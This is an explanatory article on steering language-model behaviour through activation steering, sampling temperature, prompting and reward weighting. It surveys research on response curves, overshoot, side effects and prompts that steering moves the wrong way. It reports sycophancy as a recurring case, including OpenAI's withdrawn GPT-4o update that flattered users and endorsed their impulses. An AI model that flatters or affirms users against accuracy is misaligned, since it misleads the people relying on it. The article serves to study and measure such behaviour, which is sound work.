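# Steering AI behavior when you can set direction but not magnitude

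## What does it mean to control direction but not magnitude?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The people who build or use one can adjust its behavior, making its replies more formal, more cautious or less agreeable. Most of the tools for doing so are direction-only controls, which means the operator chooses whether a behavior increases or decreases but learns only afterwards by how much. With a calibrated control, the operator can predict the resulting amount of behavior from the setting, within a stated error.

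Suppose a company's chatbot calls ordinary ideas brilliant, and the company wants it to flatter users slightly less. The company can add a sentence to the chatbot's instructions or lower a numerical setting, and be fairly confident that flattery will decrease. But it cannot predict whether flattery will fall by a tenth or almost disappear.

ChatGPT users can choose the direction of some changes to its style, but not their exact size. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a menu for warmth with the options More, Default and Less, and similar menus for enthusiasm, formatting and emojis. It explains each option with a short description and a sample reply, but gives no quantities. When OpenAI announced these settings on December 19, 2025, Tom's Guide said in *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* that it was unclear how much difference they would make.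 Developers have much finer tools, but they can also misjudge how large a change will be. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o's training that the company expected to be "fairly subtle". The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses so noticeably that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

### What the controls act on

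A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving token *i* with logit ℓᵢ the probability exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). The program draws the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Under softmax, the odds of one token against another depend only on the difference between their logits. Adding 1 to that difference always multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

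A model computes its logits through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them, and their final values determine the logits.

The system prompt and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are both outside this computation. The system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's conversation. RLHF is a stage of training that uses people's judgments of responses as a reward and makes highly rewarded responses more probable. Developers usually combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and must decide how much weight to give each. RLHF is one reason an operator may start with a flattering model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to affirm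 a user's stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment, and notes that it often grows during training on human preferences.

Operators have four main controls over all this:

- Activation steering adds a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with some behavior, to the residual stream during generation, after multiplying it by a number called the steering coefficient.
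- Sampling temperature divides the logits by a chosen number before the softmax, so that a low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens and a high one spreads it out.
- Rewording a prompt, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) calls prompt steering, changes the instructions or examples that the model reads.
- Reweighting a reward changes how much one signal counts against the others in training, and so produces a different model.

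The control setting is the coefficient, temperature, intensity word (such as "slightly"), or reward weight that the operator picks.

### The response curve

For any of these controls, an experimenter can measure the behavior at a series of settings and plot the results as a response curve. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, define the curve as the average score that a judge, in their case another language model, gives to a trait at each setting across many questions and responses. *CBMAS* (2026) applies the same idea to a forced choice between a supportive and an unsupportive answer. It varies the steering coefficient in fixed steps and records how far the model favors one answer, in both logits and probabilities.

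*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows how a model's response changes with steering strength in a case close to the company's problem, though it measures agreement instead of praise. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an opinion, such as that cats are better than dogs, and asked whether it agreed, then did the same separately with the opposite opinion. He counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both opinions more than 60% of the time. He then built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations before agreement from the average activations before disagreement. Without steering, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics 93% of the time. It agreed 33% of the time at a coefficient of 1 and 9% at a coefficient of 2. An operator who wanted slightly less agreement and tried 1, the obvious first number, would have removed about two thirds of it.

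We also have to choose what the vertical axis of the curve measures, because flattery has no natural unit. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much praise a reply contains and subtracts the amount warranted by the user's contribution and expected ability, counting only the excess. By this measure, strong encouragement is warranted for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but praising an engineer for the same sum is excessive. Two veteran schoolteachers who labeled replies for excessive praise agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two careful people could therefore draw somewhat different response curves for the same control.

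An operator can know the curve at four levels of detail. At the first level, the operator knows only the sign of the effect, meaning that positive settings give more of the behavior than the default and negative settings give less. At the second, the operator also knows the order of the settings, so 3 gives more than 2 and 2 gives more than 1. At the third, the operator knows that the steps are equal, so moving from 1 to 2 changes the behavior as much as moving from 2 to 3. At the fourth, the operator knows how much of the behavior each setting gives.

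The last three of these resemble the scales that S. S. Stevens (1946) described in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, can be changed in any way that preserves their order. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, has equal units and an arbitrary zero, so one can only multiply by a positive constant and add another constant. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, and one can only change the unit. A control is ordinal if only the order of its settings is reliable, so labeling them 1, 2, 3 gives the operator no more information than labeling them 1, 10, 11. If the steps are also equal, the control has an interval scale. If zero also means no change, it has a ratio scale, so setting 4 has twice the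 effect of setting 2, and measuring the effect at one nonzero setting is enough to calculate it for every other.

The analogy is imperfect, partly because Stevens classified measurements, whereas a control setting is a cause. A steering coefficient is a ratio scale for how much of the vector the operator adds, since 2 adds twice as much as 1. But it has no fixed relation to behavior, which is why Jin and colleagues write that its value has "no intrinsic behavioral meaning". In one of their models, a score of 60 out of 100 required a steering strength of 1.22 for the trait "evil", 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination (making things up).

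Percentages pose a different problem because they have a floor and a ceiling. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) points out that such fractions do not fit any of Stevens's types. A behavior that already occurs 95% of the time cannot increase by ten percentage points, so equal steps of the control cannot always raise the percentage by equal amounts. The operator does not need equal steps, because even a control with a very nonlinear response is calibrated once someone has measured the response curve.

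### Equal steps with unequal effects

We should expect a bend if each unit of a setting adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behavior. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). It is 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%, and it has no floor or ceiling. Suppose each unit adds exactly 1. A behavior that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.6, and setting 2 raises this to −2.6, a probability of about 7%. The same calculation gives the other entries.

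| Rate at setting 0 | Setting 2 | Setting 4 | Setting 6 | Setting 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Every step in the table is the same size in log-odds, but in the first row the step from 0 to 2 adds 6 percentage points, the step from 4 to 6 adds nearly 45, and the step from 6 to 8 adds about 17. An operator who tried setting 2 and saw almost no change might reasonably raise it to 4 and then 6, and go from a rare behavior to a dominant one. The second row shows the same control applied to a behavior that starts at 30%, where most of the change happens by setting 2.

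Starting points differ this much in practice, even within one model. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 1.3% of its replies on economics. If an operator lowered the log-odds by 2 in both subjects, the first rate would drop to about 9% and the second to about 0.2%. The first drop is 33 points and the second is about one point, so someone who tested the control only on economics would conclude that it hardly works.

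The assumption behind the arithmetic has some support. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives, in a simplified model, that steering changes the softmax's input linearly, which reweights each token's probability by an exponential factor. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and fitted a formula in which each unit of steering adds a constant to the log-odds of the persona's answer. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, and it holds only for steering strengths from −3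 to 3 for some personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for others.

Buchan's numbers fit the rule less well. In log-odds, his first unit of steering lowered agreement on the sycophantic topics by about 3.3 and his second by only about 1.6. Pooling topics that respond at different rates can produce a slowdown like this, so the rule may still hold for a single question. Even where it holds exactly, the rule gives only the shape of the curve, and the operator still needs the starting rate and the change in log-odds per unit to know its scale. Bigelow and colleagues had to estimate the change per unit from the model's behavior under steering.

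### How a setting can fail

The most familiar failure is a change of the wrong size. Behavior moves in the requested direction but goes too far, which is called overshoot, or the push is too weak to matter. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) examines requests to change properties of a text, such as its formality or reading difficulty. It calls wrong-sized changes miscalibration and measures them separately from side effects, which are unrequested changes. Larger models showed less miscalibration, but their side effects hardly improved.

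In Buchan's experiment, the vector that reduced sycophantic agreement also reduced agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement with facts fell from 96% without steering to 78% at a coefficient of 1 and 72% at 2. A test that only counted sycophantic answers would have counted the steering as a success. The GPT-4o update also had a side effect, more flattery, which nobody at OpenAI had requested. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

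Sometimes no setting gives the requested amount. A control's reachable range is the set of amounts that its available settings can produce, and it can be narrow. Jin and colleagues tested whether their steering method could produce four intensities of each of seven traits, 28 targets in all. It reached 22 of them on Llama-3.1-8B, 20 on Qwen3-8B and 14 on Gemma-3-4B. Steering harder doesn't always help, because strong steering damages the text. In Buchan's sweep, fewer than 68% of the responses were still valid answers at a coefficient of 4.

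The remaining failure is that a control can move behavior in the wrong direction on some inputs, which an average easily hides. Imagine a setting that cuts flattery by ten points on 80 out of 100 prompts and raises it by ten points on the other 20. Average flattery falls by six points, so the control appears to work. Direction can also reverse between settings. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied steering coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression typically rose at first, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined. Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect of steering in either direction with some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

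The phrase "direction-only control" implies that the operator at least knows which way behavior will go. Even this modest claim has to be tested for a particular model, range of settings and kind of prompt. The operator has to use held-out prompts, which played no part in building the control, and count how many of them shifted behavior the right way as well as checking which way it moved on average.

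## What happens inside a model as a steering coefficient is raised?

Activation steering is the easiest of the four controls to trace inside the model, because the operator adds a known vector at a known place. The effect depends on the length of the original activation, the later layers, and the softmax.

### Making and adding a steering vector

The usual recipe is the subtraction of averages that Buchan used. The operator runs two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as flattering and frank replies to the same questions, through the model and records the residual stream at one chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference of the means:

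v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for texts that show the behavior and μ₋ the average for texts that don't. Most of what the two sets share, such as topic and grammar, cancels in the subtraction. While the model generates text, the operator replaces the activation h at that layer with

h ← h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. Every later layer then works on the altered activation.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. They then added the vector at a chosen position in the user's prompt. With the love vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A wedding vector, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, produced wedding-related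 words in over 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without steering. The researchers found the layer and the coefficient by trial, and the coefficient was usually below 15.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues instead averaged over hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behavior and once by the letter of the opposite answer, and they recorded the activations at that letter. They then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. To choose a layer, they tested every one with coefficients of −1 and 1. Layer 13 and its neighbors had the largest effect in the 7-billion-parameter model.

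Panickssery and colleagues wrote that the coefficient allows "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior", but their results support a weaker claim. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction from developers was 0.45 at a coefficient of −1, 0.57 at 0 and 0.83 at 1, so raising the coefficient from 0 changed the probability more than twice as much as lowering it did. Steering in either direction slightly reduced sycophancy, for which the three values were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. The researchers restricted the range of coefficients because larger ones made open-ended replies worse.

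### A simplified model of steering strength

Magamed Taimeskhanov, Samuel Vaiter and Damien Garreau worked out mathematically what the coefficient does in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. A real language model is too complicated for this, so they analyzed a simpler one. In it, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows a context of its own concept with probability a_z, and any other context with a lower probability b_z. The model stores one activation for each context and multiplies it directly by a fixed matrix W to get the logits. Its training is perfect, so its probabilities match those in the data exactly.

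In this model, adding αv to the activation adds αWv to the logits. Each token's logit therefore changes by α times a fixed number M(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and that the softmax ignores. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones. (The paper calls this number the token's log-odds, but it compares two sets of contexts, so "log-ratio" avoids confusion with the log-odds of a behavior.) Steering turns the original probability p(z) into

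p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ_y p(y) exp(αM(y))

M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

Suppose a model has to choose one of four words to describe a user's ordinary idea, and the operator steers toward praise. With invented but consistent values of M, the formula gives these probabilities (rounded):

| Next word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
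|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 3 | 0.5% | 6.6% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 77.3% | 96.2% |
| good | 2 | 8.0% | 38.7% | 60.6% | 43.8% | 22.6% | 3.8% |
| fine | 0 | 82.5% | 54.0% | 11.4% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| flawed | −2 | 9.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| either word of praise | | 8.5% | 45.2% | 88.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

"Good" is a word of praise, and yet steering toward praise eventually makes it rarer. The reason is in the slope of the formula:

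dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains while its own M is above this average and loses once it is below. But steering keeps moving probability toward tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising. In the example it passes 2 just before α = 2, and that is where "good" peaks. It never passes 3, so "brilliant" gains throughout.

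Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the simplified model, with any vocabulary, the probability of almost every token rises to a single peak and then falls as α increases. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which always rise, and those with the lowest, which always fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it. Many of those outside it peak at a negative α, so their probability only falls as an operator raises α from zero.

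The probability of the whole target concept never turns back. It follows an S-shaped curve,

P_α = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + ν(α))))

where r is the concept's log-odds without steering and ν(α) is the amount that steering has added. ν grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If that gap stayed constant, every unit of α would add the same amount to the log-odds, which is the rule that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to Llama. The gap changes as probability moves between tokens, so the rule is only approximate. In the example, the first unit of α adds 2.2 to the log-odds of praise and the fourth adds 2.7.

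Raising α from 3 to 6 barely changes how many replies contain praise, but the share that use "brilliant" rises from about half to nearly all. The praise becomes more extravagant, which an operator who only counts replies containing praise would miss.

The probability of other concepts can fall toward zero even if the steering vector does not oppose them. "Fine" has an M of 0, so its weight in the numerator never changes, but the weights of the words of praise grow to make up nearly all of the total. For any concept that contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens, the limit formula gives a probability of zero as α becomes very large in either direction. One sentence in the paper describes this limit as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula and its proof give zero.

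Steering also makes the model worse at predicting text. Cross-entropy loss measures this: it is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For small α, the loss increases by approximately

½ α² × (the variance of M under the model's unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts)

There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, where the slope is zero, so a small α barely raises the loss. The concept's probability initially changes in proportion to α. In the four-word example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the added praise, from 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points, but quadruples the added loss, from 0.0036 to 0.0147. Weak steering therefore adds little loss relative to its effect, at least while this approximation holds.

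### Very large coefficients

In the simplified model, increasing α without limit leaves only the tokens with the highest M. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, behave differently because they normalize their activations. A common normalization method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its length, multiplies it by a constant, and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. The result has about the same length regardless of the activation's original length.

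Each later block of the network reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the stream. Since its input is bounded, its output is bounded too. The stream at the last layer is therefore

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later blocks have added. R(α) changes with α but never exceeds a fixed size, whereas αv grows without limit. Before computing the logits, the model normalizes this sum once more, and normalization keeps its direction but discards its length. Dividing the sum by α gives v + (h + R(α))/α, and the second part shrinks to nothing. As α grows, the logits approach

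W × Norm(v)

The prompt influenced the output only through h and R(α), so it no longer has any effect when α is very large. If the operator adds the vector at every position, the model draws each new token from the same distribution, regardless of what the user asked or what the model has already written. A very large negative α gives the same result with −v in place of v.

Raising the coefficient from 1,000 to 2,000 changes almost nothing, since αv already makes up nearly the whole sum. This is the clearest case of a coefficient that no longer controls the output. The loss must also level off instead of continuing to grow with α², because the output has settled on one distribution.

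### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts embodying each concept. The contrasting texts either expressed the opposite or came from the model to be steered, given an empty prompt. At each coefficient, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. They measured loss separately, on a million tokens of web text.

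The rise and fall of single tokens' probabilities appeared across models and concepts, as did the valley-shaped loss curve around zero and its plateau at large coefficients. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under steering toward sycophancy included "brilliant", "superior", "admiring" and "impeccable", as one would expect if the output depended on the vector alone. The simplified model was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. Those tokens had the most extreme values of M when the experimenters steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered a middle layer.

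The predicted S-shaped curve for whole concepts fit the results less closely, and the appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and lying gave messier curves than joy. For some combinations, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of coefficients, so the output degenerated and the concept appeared less often before recovering.

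Some of the irregularity came from the judge. When the experimenters steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Most of it disappeared when the experimenters rewrote the judge's instructions to include examples of near misses. An operator who trusted the original curve would have mistaken the gloomy text produced at a weak setting for evil text.

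The judge's instructions also help explain why the curve is S-shaped. The judge had to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts outcomes into understeering, successful steering and oversteering, and finds that success rises with the coefficient and then falls, in an inverted U. The two results are compatible because strongly steered text can be full of the concept but useless as a reply, so the shape of the curve depends on whether the judge scores the concept's presence or the reply's usefulness.

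### What the theory leaves out

Several of the assumptions are false of real models. Words belong to many concepts, and a prompt usually mixes several. Abstract traits such as sycophancy do not correspond to a fixed list of tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge this and make the assumptions anyway to isolate the effect of α. The proofs about single tokens and concepts also leave out the layers after the steered one. This omission is more serious because those layers can counteract a small steering change.

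*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that activations lie in regions where small changes barely affect the output, while a small change at a boundary can affect it a lot. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied the same effect in six models. They rotated an activation at an early layer, usually the second, and measured how much the activation near the end of the network changed. It changed little until the angle of rotation was large enough. This plateau was narrower along directions built from contrasting prompts, like steering vectors, than along even blends of two such directions, which suggests that the later layers respond to the unblended directions in particular.

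In the simplified model, by contrast, the logits start to move in proportion to α as soon as it rises above zero. A real response curve may therefore be flatter near zero than the theory predicts, and steeper afterwards. If an operator sees no effect at two weak settings, that doesn't show that a stronger third setting will be safe. The plateau is probably milder in ordinary steering, because operators usually steer in the middle of the network, and plateaus are less pronounced when fewer layers lie between the change and the measurement.

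For practical use, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing α in two steps:

1. Find α⋆, the largest coefficient before the model clearly degenerates, for example by concentrating its probability on a few tokens or by ignoring the prompt.
2. Between 0 and α⋆, choose the coefficient that makes the concept most common while keeping the damage within a budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

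This narrows the search and suits an operator who wants as much of a behavior as the model can tolerate. A company that wants its chatbot to flatter slightly less needs a specific amount, which a rule for finding the maximum doesn't provide.

### Angle and length

In the update h ← h + αv, the single coefficient α generally affects both the direction of the activation and its length, usually called its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate these two effects in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* and test what each one does.

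Take a steering vector scaled to length 1, and an activation of length r whose angle to that vector has cosine c. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After the operator adds α times the vector, the new length and cosine are

length = √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

cosine = (rc + α) / length

The same steering coefficient α can have quite different effects depending on the length of the activation. Suppose α is 50, the steering vector has unit length, and the activation starts out perpendicular to it. If the activation's length is 100, its cosine with the vector rises to 0.45 and it becomes 12% longer. If the activation's length is 50, the cosine rises to 0.71 and it becomes 41% longer.

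We can also run the calculation backwards. To reach a cosine of γ, the operator needs

α = r × (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

If an activation of length r starts perpendicular to the steering direction, the coefficient α must be 0.31r to reach a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, 0.98r to reach 0.7 and 2.06r to reach 0.9. Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes a larger increase in α than moving from 0 to 0.7. The required coefficient is proportional to r, which is why some researchers express α as a fraction of the activation's length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does.

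A fixed coefficient rotates activations by similar amounts in some models and by very uneven amounts in others, depending on how much the activations vary in length. Aparin and Gaintseva measured activation lengths three quarters of the way through seven models, at the last token of prompts from ten collections of text. In the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the average length. In Gemma-2-9B it was 53%, which they attribute to additional normalization steps in Gemma's design.

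To find out whether the direction or the length of an activation encodes a concept, the experimenters trained simple classifiers to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. With the full activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier identified the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset with 92.5% accuracy. When they rescaled every activation to length 1, which left only its direction, accuracy was 92.4%. With the length alone it was 53.4%, barely better than guessing. The pattern held for every model and dataset, and no classifier that used only length got above 58%.

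A classifier shows where information is, but not what happens when someone changes it. The more direct test fixed the angle and varied the length. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation to a chosen cosine with the steering vector, then either kept its original length or multiplied it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured the change in the target behavior, and also perplexity, which is the exponential of cross-entropy loss and rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. These are averages over the models and datasets, with perplexity given as a multiple of its unsteered value:

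| Cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Behavior change, original length | Behavior change, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

Length made little difference to the behavior, but at a cosine of 0.7 the extra 20% of length cut perplexity from 152 times normal to 84 times. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability, so an operator should set them separately. The evidence that the angle controls the concept is good, within the three model families and the few fairly simple concepts they tested. The effect of length on stability matters less in practice than the drop in perplexity suggests, since a model at 84 times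 normal is hardly more usable than one at 152 times. At a cosine of 0.3, where the damage was moderate, length had almost no effect on behavior or perplexity.

It is unclear why the activation's length matters. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so it can represent the rest of the context along with the steered concept. But each block normalizes its input, so making the activation 20% longer barely changes the normalized input to the next block. It does make that block's own contribution smaller relative to the activation. Length may therefore work by limiting how far later layers can turn the activation after steering, though the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

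Setting the angle directly gives the operator a more meaningful number than α. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) had already recast steering as a rotation for this purpose. With the formula above, the operator can calculate a separate coefficient for each token so that every activation reaches the requested cosine. A single coefficient tuned to give the same average cosine leaves individual tokens widely spread around it. But a precise angle still does not give a precise amount of behavior. In the table, tripling the cosine from 0.1 to 0.3 nearly quadrupled the effect at the original length, the next increase added less than a point, and the last cut the effect by about half.

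Even together, the angle and length of the steered activations don't determine what goes wrong under strong steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares two interventions on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts. One suppressed a single feature and the other suppressed several together. Both left activations about one and a half times their original length, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the originals. Suppressing the single feature filled the model's replies with stock phrases about strategy, while suppressing several reduced them to placeholder text.

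## Does the same steering coefficient have the same effect everywhere?

A coefficient that works well on one prompt can have almost no effect on another, or the opposite effect. Early studies of steering mostly missed this because they reported averages over many prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used the method of Panickssery and colleagues but examined every prompt separately.

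### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of questions about a chatbot's behavior, such as whether it would take a small reward now over a larger one later. Only one of the answers on offer showed the behavior. For each question they recorded

m = logit of the answer that shows the behavior − logit of the opposite answer

Under softmax, m is also the log-odds of the first answer against the second. The researchers measured m at seven coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of the coefficient adds about 2 to the log-odds. If the slope for an input is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and the researchers call that input "anti-steerable".

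Slopes varied widely within every behavior, and some were always negative. For several behaviors, nearly half the inputs were reversed.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had balanced the training questions so that the intended answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. The vectors still worked better with one letter or word than with the other, and which letter worked better differed between behaviors. An operator can't remove this effect by correcting for a model's general preference for answering A, because the letter changes how strongly the model responds to steering. For many behaviors, most of the variation remained unexplained.

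The ranking of behaviors by how easily they could be steered was more consistent. Behaviors that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7b-Chat were usually easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, then applied a vector made without those instructions. The ordering mostly stayed the same, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the slopes were smaller on average. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the instructions had changed the model's unsteered behavior a lot, which is a drawback for an operator who wants a model to do something it rarely does.

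Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would produce more reliable vectors. They compared seven types of prompt on 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B. Some had the answer filled in, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, some included five worked examples, and others combined these. At a coefficient of 1, every type raised the average log-odds of the intended answer, and none was clearly the best. But steering lowered the log-odds on about a third of held-out questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

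Braun (2025) extends these experiments in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and reports that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the type of training prompt. For the six most steerable behaviors, steering raised the log-odds by 2.1 to 3.2 on average but had the opposite effect on 10% to 23% of questions. For the six least steerable, it had the opposite effect on about half the questions, and with some types of prompt even the average effect was negative.

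Vectors built for the same behavior from different types of prompts could point in quite different directions, with cosines between them as low as 0.07. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one vector were mostly easy to steer with the others, but this was much less true of individual questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the correlation across questions was negative. A question that one vector steers in the wrong direction may therefore be steered correctly by another, so an operator who rebuilds a vector has to test it again.

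These percentages do not show how much damage the reversals do. A question counts as reversed whether its log-odds fall by 0.01 or by 3, and neither fall necessarily changes the model's answer.

### How an average can rise while most prompts fall

Suppose an operator tests a vector on ten prompts, and without steering the model shows the behavior half the time on each. Each unit of the coefficient adds 2 to the log-odds of the behavior on four prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the other six. The average slope is (4 × 2 − 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5, so the vector appears to work, although it makes the behavior less likely on most of the prompts.

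| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on each of the four prompts | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
| Probability on each of the six prompts | 50% | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| Average log-odds | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average probability | 50% | 58% | 55% | 47% |

In the last two rows, average log-odds continue to rise after a coefficient of 1, but the average probability falls, and by a coefficient of 4 the behavior is rarer than it was without steering. The four responsive prompts are already close to 100% at a coefficient of 2, so their probabilities can barely rise further, while those of the other six can still fall substantially. A positive steerability score therefore doesn't guarantee that the behavior becomes more frequent, even when every prompt follows the log-odds rule exactly.

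### Why some vectors are more reliable than others

Braun and colleagues found two geometric properties that predict which steering vectors are reliable.

One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the vector and the activation differences of the individual training pairs. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when the operator averages them, which leaves a short vector:

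‖v‖ = average of (‖Δᵢ‖ × cos θᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the difference for training pair *i*, θᵢ is its angle to v, and the double bars denote length. In Braun's thesis, the differences were typically about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Within each behavior the differences were fairly similar in length, so the average cosines must have been roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

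A coefficient of 1 adds the whole vector, which cancellation makes smaller for behaviors whose training pairs disagree. An operator could compensate with a larger coefficient, but on questions where steering has the reverse effect, that would probably move the answers further in the wrong direction.

The other property is how well the vector separates activations that show the behavior from activations that don't. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their averages and calculated

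d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

Adding the vector once moves the average of the negative group onto the average of the positive group. If both groups are compact and far apart, most negative activations end up among the positive ones. If the groups overlap, an activation's position along the vector's direction is only weakly related to the behavior, and moving it that way is less likely to change the model's answer.

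Across the 36 behaviors, both properties correlated with larger effects and fewer reversals. These correlations come from one layer of one model, and Braun notes that both properties may arise because the model represents some behaviors along a single direction and others in a more complicated way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds some support from an artificial setup where the true direction was known. In that setup, measures of separation like these correlated strongly with how closely the recovered vector matched the true direction. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), for most behaviors, the layers with the highest d′ were at or near the best layer for steering.

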